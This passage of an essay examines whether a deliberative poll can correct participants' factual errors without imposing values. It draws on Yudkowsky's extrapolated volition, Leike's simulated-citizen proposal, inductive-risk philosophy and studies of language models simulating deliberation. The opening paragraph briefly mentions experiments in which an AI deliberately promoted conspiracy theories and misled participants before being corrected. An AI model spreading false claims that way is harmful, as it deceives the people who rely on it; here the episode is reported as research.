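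Such records would also let organisers find everyone who had received a false answer and send them a correction before the final survey. In a conventional poll, organisers may never hear of a false claim made in a small group. In experiments by Costello and colleagues in which an AI promoted conspiracy theories, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims brought belief below its original level. But the corrections came immediately, and the researchers already knew which participants the AI had misled.

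## Whether errors of fact can be identified without value judgments

Organisers who correct a chatbot's false answers first have to decide which answers were false. Anyone trying to estimate an idealised opinion has the same task. Deliberative polls try to measure such opinions, and some AI researchers would like future systems to act on them. Both assume that somebody can remove people's factual errors without favouring some of their values over others. The circularity argument challenges that assumption:

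1. Idealised opinion is the opinion people would hold without their factual errors.
2. To find it, someone needs a standard for what counts as a factual error.
3. That standard rests partly on values.
4. Those values therefore help to determine the idealised opinion.
5. But the purpose of finding the idealised opinion was to learn which values people would support on reflection. The values being tested have helped to set the test.

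If the standard comes from the participants' own values, the process may simply return the views they started with. Using the organisers' values instead isn't strictly circular, but it brings in judgments that the participants never made.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Even if that step is true, it causes no problem when people with very different values would identify the same errors. The argument therefore matters most for claims that some of them would correct and others would leave alone.

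### What people would want "if we knew more"

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a future superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would then look for wishes that most people shared.

Yudkowsky explains "knew more" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, since he would have chosen it if he had known the answer to a "question of simple fact".

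Anyone can find Fred's mistake without a value judgment by opening the boxes. But suppose box A is empty and box B contains a laboratory-grown diamond. It is chemically a diamond, but Fred may want only a stone that formed in the earth. Whether box B contains what he was looking for then depends on what he values in a diamond.

Yudkowsky recognised that judging who is wise risks circularity. An AI can't discover the right definition of wisdom by working out what people would choose if they were wiser, because it would already need the definition. His solution was for the AI to work out first how people would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then what people who were wiser by that definition would want. This works if the AI can tell what it means to know more without relying on values, but according to the circularity argument, it can't.

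In a harder example than the boxes, Fred's people hope to become "celestial beings of pure energy", and Yudkowsky assumes that Fred will come to see this as a myth. Many real religious beliefs are much harder to check. Yudkowsky also imagines al-Qaeda programmers who accept the design because they expect humanity to embrace Islam after enough reflection. People can agree on the phrase "if we knew more" and still disagree about what there is to know.

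Fishkin asks what people would think under good conditions. Answering that requires a similar correction, since one of the conditions is an accurate briefing. In Korea JoongAng Daily, he objects to technocrats applying their own values. The same objection therefore applies to the advisory board whenever accuracy depends on values, though participants can at least argue with a briefing.

### Leike's simulated public

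Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed moving towards Yudkowsky's goal by using existing language models to simulate a group of citizens. He explains in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) that gathering a reasonably representative group of real citizens costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while AI developers face millions of small questions about values.

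Developers would first record people from varied backgrounds deliberating about such questions. They would then train a language model to imitate each participant from a page or two about that person's background and experiences. Copies of the model would deliberate on new questions, and a voting rule or a negotiated compromise would combine their views. A ChatGPT user who objected to an answer could press a button to start a simulated deliberation, read the whole discussion and join in.

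In the recorded deliberations, AI would do as much of the cognitive work as possible so that people could concentrate on values. It would write a Wikipedia-style briefing, as neutral as possible, that covers a range of arguments and any scientific uncertainty. According to a footnote, though, Wikipedia isn't perfectly neutral and reflects its moderators' views.

Leike would also leave factual questions out of the collection, on the grounds that they usually involve no values. But Leike gives "which drugs are safe to approve" as an example of a future decision that involves values. That looks like a factual question, and a developer who classified it as one would not put it to the simulated public.

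The proposal acknowledges that people who know nothing about a subject may not know what to ask, and that whoever helps them start could push them towards a particular conclusion. It also acknowledges that people's values tend to change as they become better educated and more critical. Making simulated citizens better informed may therefore change the values they were supposed to represent.

### Can a board check whether something is cruel?

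People use "cruel", like "safe", both to describe and to judge. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people could separate the two. On his view, "Keeping hens in these cages is cruel" would become a description of the cages and a condemnation of them. A board could then check the description and let participants decide whether to condemn the cages.

Hilary Putnam rejected this solution in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004). He argued, in a sentence the Mises Review quotes, that nobody can state the "descriptive meaning" of "cruel" without using that word or a synonym. A board could report how much space each hen has and how often hens break bones, but it would choose those measurements because it already had some idea of what is bad about caging hens.

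This shows that values guide the choice of measurements, but not that they affect the results. Two people who disagree about whether the cages are cruel can still count the same number of broken bones. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, rejects the distinction but doubts that the existence of words like "cruel" can refute it alone.

### How sure is sure enough?

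The worse a mistake would be, the more evidence a board should require before it calls something a fact. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that we need stronger evidence that a drug is not toxic than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

The same reasoning can give two people different standards for one claim. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close a factory that releases a chemical into its river, and the evidence gives a 90% chance that the chemical is harmless at current levels. The board can state as a fact that it is harmless, or present this as an open question. If *p* is the probability that the chemical is harmless, the expected costs of error are:

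- stating it as a fact: (1 − p) × the cost of wrongly calling it harmless
- leaving it open: p × the cost of wrongly leaving it open

Stating it as a fact has the lower expected cost when:

p > cost of wrongly calling it harmless ÷ (sum of the two costs)

A parent and a factory worker on the board might weigh the errors differently.

| | Cost of wrongly calling it harmless | Cost of wrongly leaving it open | Probability required |
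|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Factory worker | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The worker and the parent both accept the 90% figure. The worker would correct a resident who doubted that the chemical was harmless, but the parent would not think that resident was mistaken.

The difference could decide the poll. Suppose that 30 of 100 residents want to close the factory whatever the health risk, because they object to anyone polluting the river. Another 30 want to close it only if the chemical might cause cancer, and the other 40 want to keep it open. Support for closure would be 30% with the worker's briefing and 60% with the parent's. The result depends on how one weighs illness against lost jobs, which is a large part of what the town was trying to decide.

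### Reporting the probability instead

The board could print the 90% figure and let residents decide whether it is high enough. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a similar objection to Rudner's argument, holding that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 90%.

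Rudner's answer is correct, but it matters less for the town. Few residents would change their minds if the right figure were 88%, whereas wrongly calling the chemical harmless could change many minds. The board can also give a range. Reporting the probability therefore removes much of the problem when experts can estimate one, though many participants may find a probability harder to use than a plain answer.

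Another philosopher, Isaac Levi, objected that values are needed to decide how to act but not to decide what to believe. Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's defenders have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Levi. Even if Levi is right about scientists, an advisory board doesn't only form beliefs, but also publishes a text that other people will use to make a decision. Steele (2012) accepts in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

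Values may also have affected the research behind the 90% figure. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) examines experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers compare exposed animals with a control group and must decide how large a difference counts as an effect. A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. To reduce both errors, researchers need a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

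Douglas argues that researchers should consider the consequences of error when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Some philosophers would leave that judgment to the people who use the research, but Douglas points out that those people never see many of the choices. An advisory board that checked a briefing against a published study might not see them either. The board could ask scientists with different views on the risk whether another reasonable method would have changed the study's figures much.

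### Missing facts

A person can have no false beliefs about a subject and still be badly informed. Whether organisers should treat a gap in someone's knowledge as an error depends on whether the missing fact is relevant.

Rudner discussed an older argument that science involves values because scientists choose which problems to study. He thought it weak, since opponents could reply that the choice comes before the scientific work begins. Briefing writers can't make that reply, because choosing facts is a large part of their work. In the Korean poll, for example, the disputes over tritium and generating capacity were partly about which true facts participants needed.

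In the town, a briefing could mention the factory's 200 jobs, the decline in fishing or a filter that would remove most of the chemical. Which of these are relevant depends on what residents care about, but the organisers are holding the poll to find out what residents care about once they know the relevant facts.

Organisers can try to address this problem by working in rounds. They begin with a rough selection of information, let residents ask for more, and revise the briefing as they learn what people consider important. Yudkowsky similarly allows an AI to revise its standards repeatedly until they stop changing. However, he notes that different starting definitions may lead to different stable results. Likewise, two residents who rely on different sources, such as the health department and a campaign group, may each come to trust their own source more.

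A later version of Yudkowsky's proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is based on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. Any real briefing has to select facts, but this version would largely remove that need. The AI would still need a standard for what counts as knowledge, or would have to give people probabilities instead.

### Errors that don't depend on values

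Many factual errors are errors regardless of what people value. An opponent of nuclear power could find the Korean coalition's mistake about the land needed for solar power as easily as a supporter could. Choosing to discuss solar power may involve values, but that choice doesn't affect whether the calculation is correct.

Strong evidence also makes differences in values less important. If a claim is 99.99% certain, someone who wanted to leave it open would have to think that stating it if it is false would be more than 9,999 times as bad as leaving it open if it is true. Few people would think this about Barack Obama's birthplace or the human cause of recent warming. If a claim is 90% certain, the ratio only has to be more than nine, and reasonable people could easily differ by that much.

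Douglas also limits values to an indirect role. They can help determine how much evidence is enough, but they are not themselves evidence. The factory worker can require less proof that the chemical is harmless because a false alarm would put people out of work, but cannot treat the threat to jobs as evidence that it is harmless.

Step 3 is therefore true of only some corrections. The claims most affected are those with moderately strong evidence and those that use words such as "safe" or "cruel". Even when errors are clear, a board still has to choose which ones to correct. If it corrected only the mistakes made by the factory's critics, the result would be slanted even if every correction were accurate.

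### Letting opponents agree on the text

One reply to the circularity argument is to print as fact only what the opposing sides accept. If the parent and the worker both approve a sentence despite their different standards, neither has imposed a standard on the other. They might agree to write that tests have found no harm but cannot rule out a small risk. Each side also has a reason to look for loaded words in the other's draft.

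Agreement is much less useful for finding omissions. The company and the campaign group might both prefer not to mention the filter, the company because it is expensive and the group because it weakens the case for closing the factory. Someone who fishes downstream would want the briefing to mention it but may not be on the board. Choosing which groups must agree is a judgment about whose concerns matter.

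The two sides can also agree on something false, or one side can reject something true because it would hurt its case. If either side can veto any sentence, the briefing may contain mostly facts that don't help anyone decide.

### Printing both sides' notes

Organisers can avoid the veto by printing a disputed claim with a note from each side. In the town, one note could explain why a 90% chance that the chemical is safe is reassuring, and the other could explain why a 10% risk of harm is too high. Residents could then apply their own standards, and the board wouldn't have to decide whether doubting the chemical's safety is an error.

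Giving both sides equal space works well when they accept the same evidence and disagree about whether it is enough. When one side is wrong, however, equal space can make a false claim look as plausible as a true one. Either side could also dispute sound evidence just to get a note printed beside it. To prevent this, the organisers would have to decide which disputes are genuine, and so would again have to apply their own standard for error.

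Notes also change what the poll measures. Some residents will believe the wrong note, so the final survey will record what people think after hearing both sides, not what they would think without factual errors. That is still worth knowing, and many deliberative polls may measure it in practice. But this approach abandons the definition in step 1 instead of showing how to meet it.

### Keeping only the results that hold under every briefing

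A more demanding reply is to accept that no briefing is neutral and commission several, each accurate but written from a different point of view. The organisers assign the briefings to participants at random and report only the conclusions that a majority of each briefing's readers supports. Suppose the town did this with three briefings and got the following results.

| Proposal | Support with the company's briefing | Support with the campaigners' briefing | Support with the fishing club's briefing | Majority in all three? |
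|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the factory | 30% | 60% | 55% | No |
| Make the company pay for regular water tests | 72% | 84% | 80% | Yes |
| Make the company fit a filter | 58% | 66% | 77% | Yes |

The town could be fairly confident that residents want testing and a filter, because neither result depends on accepting one side's account of the facts. It would also learn that residents' support for closing the factory depends on which briefing they receive. The organisers could then look for the differences between the briefings that change support, perhaps by changing one disputed fact at a time.

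Of the three replies, this one deals most directly with the circularity argument. Values still affect each briefing, but the reported conclusions don't depend on any one set of values. This protection is limited by the range of briefings. If all three leave out a cheap replacement for the chemical, the support for a filter may result from that shared omission.

Organisers also have to decide which briefings are accurate enough to include. Without a limit, someone could write a briefing claiming that the filter poisons fish, and support for the filter might disappear. Organisers can exclude such a claim if the evidence against it is strong enough to satisfy people with very different values. For borderline claims, they could include versions that treat the evidence differently, but they would still have to decide which claims are borderline.

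Adding more briefings gives better protection against slant but makes real agreement harder to detect. Suppose 500 participants are divided equally among five briefings, and 55% of the population would support a proposal after reading any of them. Because of random variation, all five groups of 100 would show a majority only about 36% of the time, so the organisers would usually reject a conclusion that held under every briefing. Recruiting more people would make the poll cost more, and using a statistical test that allows for chance would make its answers less certain.

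Yudkowsky also suggests trying more than one definition of what people "want", but for a different purpose. In one version, the AI tries a second order of evaluation only if the first produces no agreement, and gives up if the second fails too. Yudkowsky keeps the number of attempts small so that programmers can't search for an answer they like. This procedure wouldn't reveal whether a result that appears under one definition would disappear under the other, whereas the test with several briefings requires the result to appear with every briefing.

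### Testing many briefings on simulated people

Developers could run such a test with simulated participants, trying hundreds of versions for less than the cost of one real event. Leike suggests repeating a simulated deliberation with different participants and ways of combining their views to see how much the outcome changes. Developers could also vary the briefing. The results would be useful only if the simulated participants responded to information as real people do.

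Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Korean nuclear poll in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They gave each of six language models 498 profiles based on real respondents to the first survey, including their age, sex, province, occupation and party. After the simulated participants read short summaries of both sides' arguments, their support for resuming construction fell in five of the six models, by up to 28 percentage points. Among real participants who took a side, support rose from 57% to 59% over the corresponding period. All six simulations ended with a majority for stopping construction, the opposite of the real result.

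Jang and colleagues varied the starting opinions of simulated groups in separate tests on environmental and family policy. With their main model, groups ended up with similar positions on six of seven questions, whether they began unanimous on either side or evenly divided. Participants also changed their positions about as much when they couldn't see one another's arguments as when they could. A conclusion that stays the same even when the participants change might therefore reflect the model's leaning.

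Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, found a related problem in 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents began with about a third of the diversity of views of the human assemblies. If simulated readers are that similar, several briefings may appear to lead to the same conclusion only because none of them holds the view that would have made a difference.

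Neither study trained models on recorded deliberations as Leike proposed, so that method might do better. Leike also proposed continuing to check some of the simulated results against real people. If a test used several briefings, those checks would have to include people who had read different versions, because a simulation could match human opinion after one briefing but not after another.
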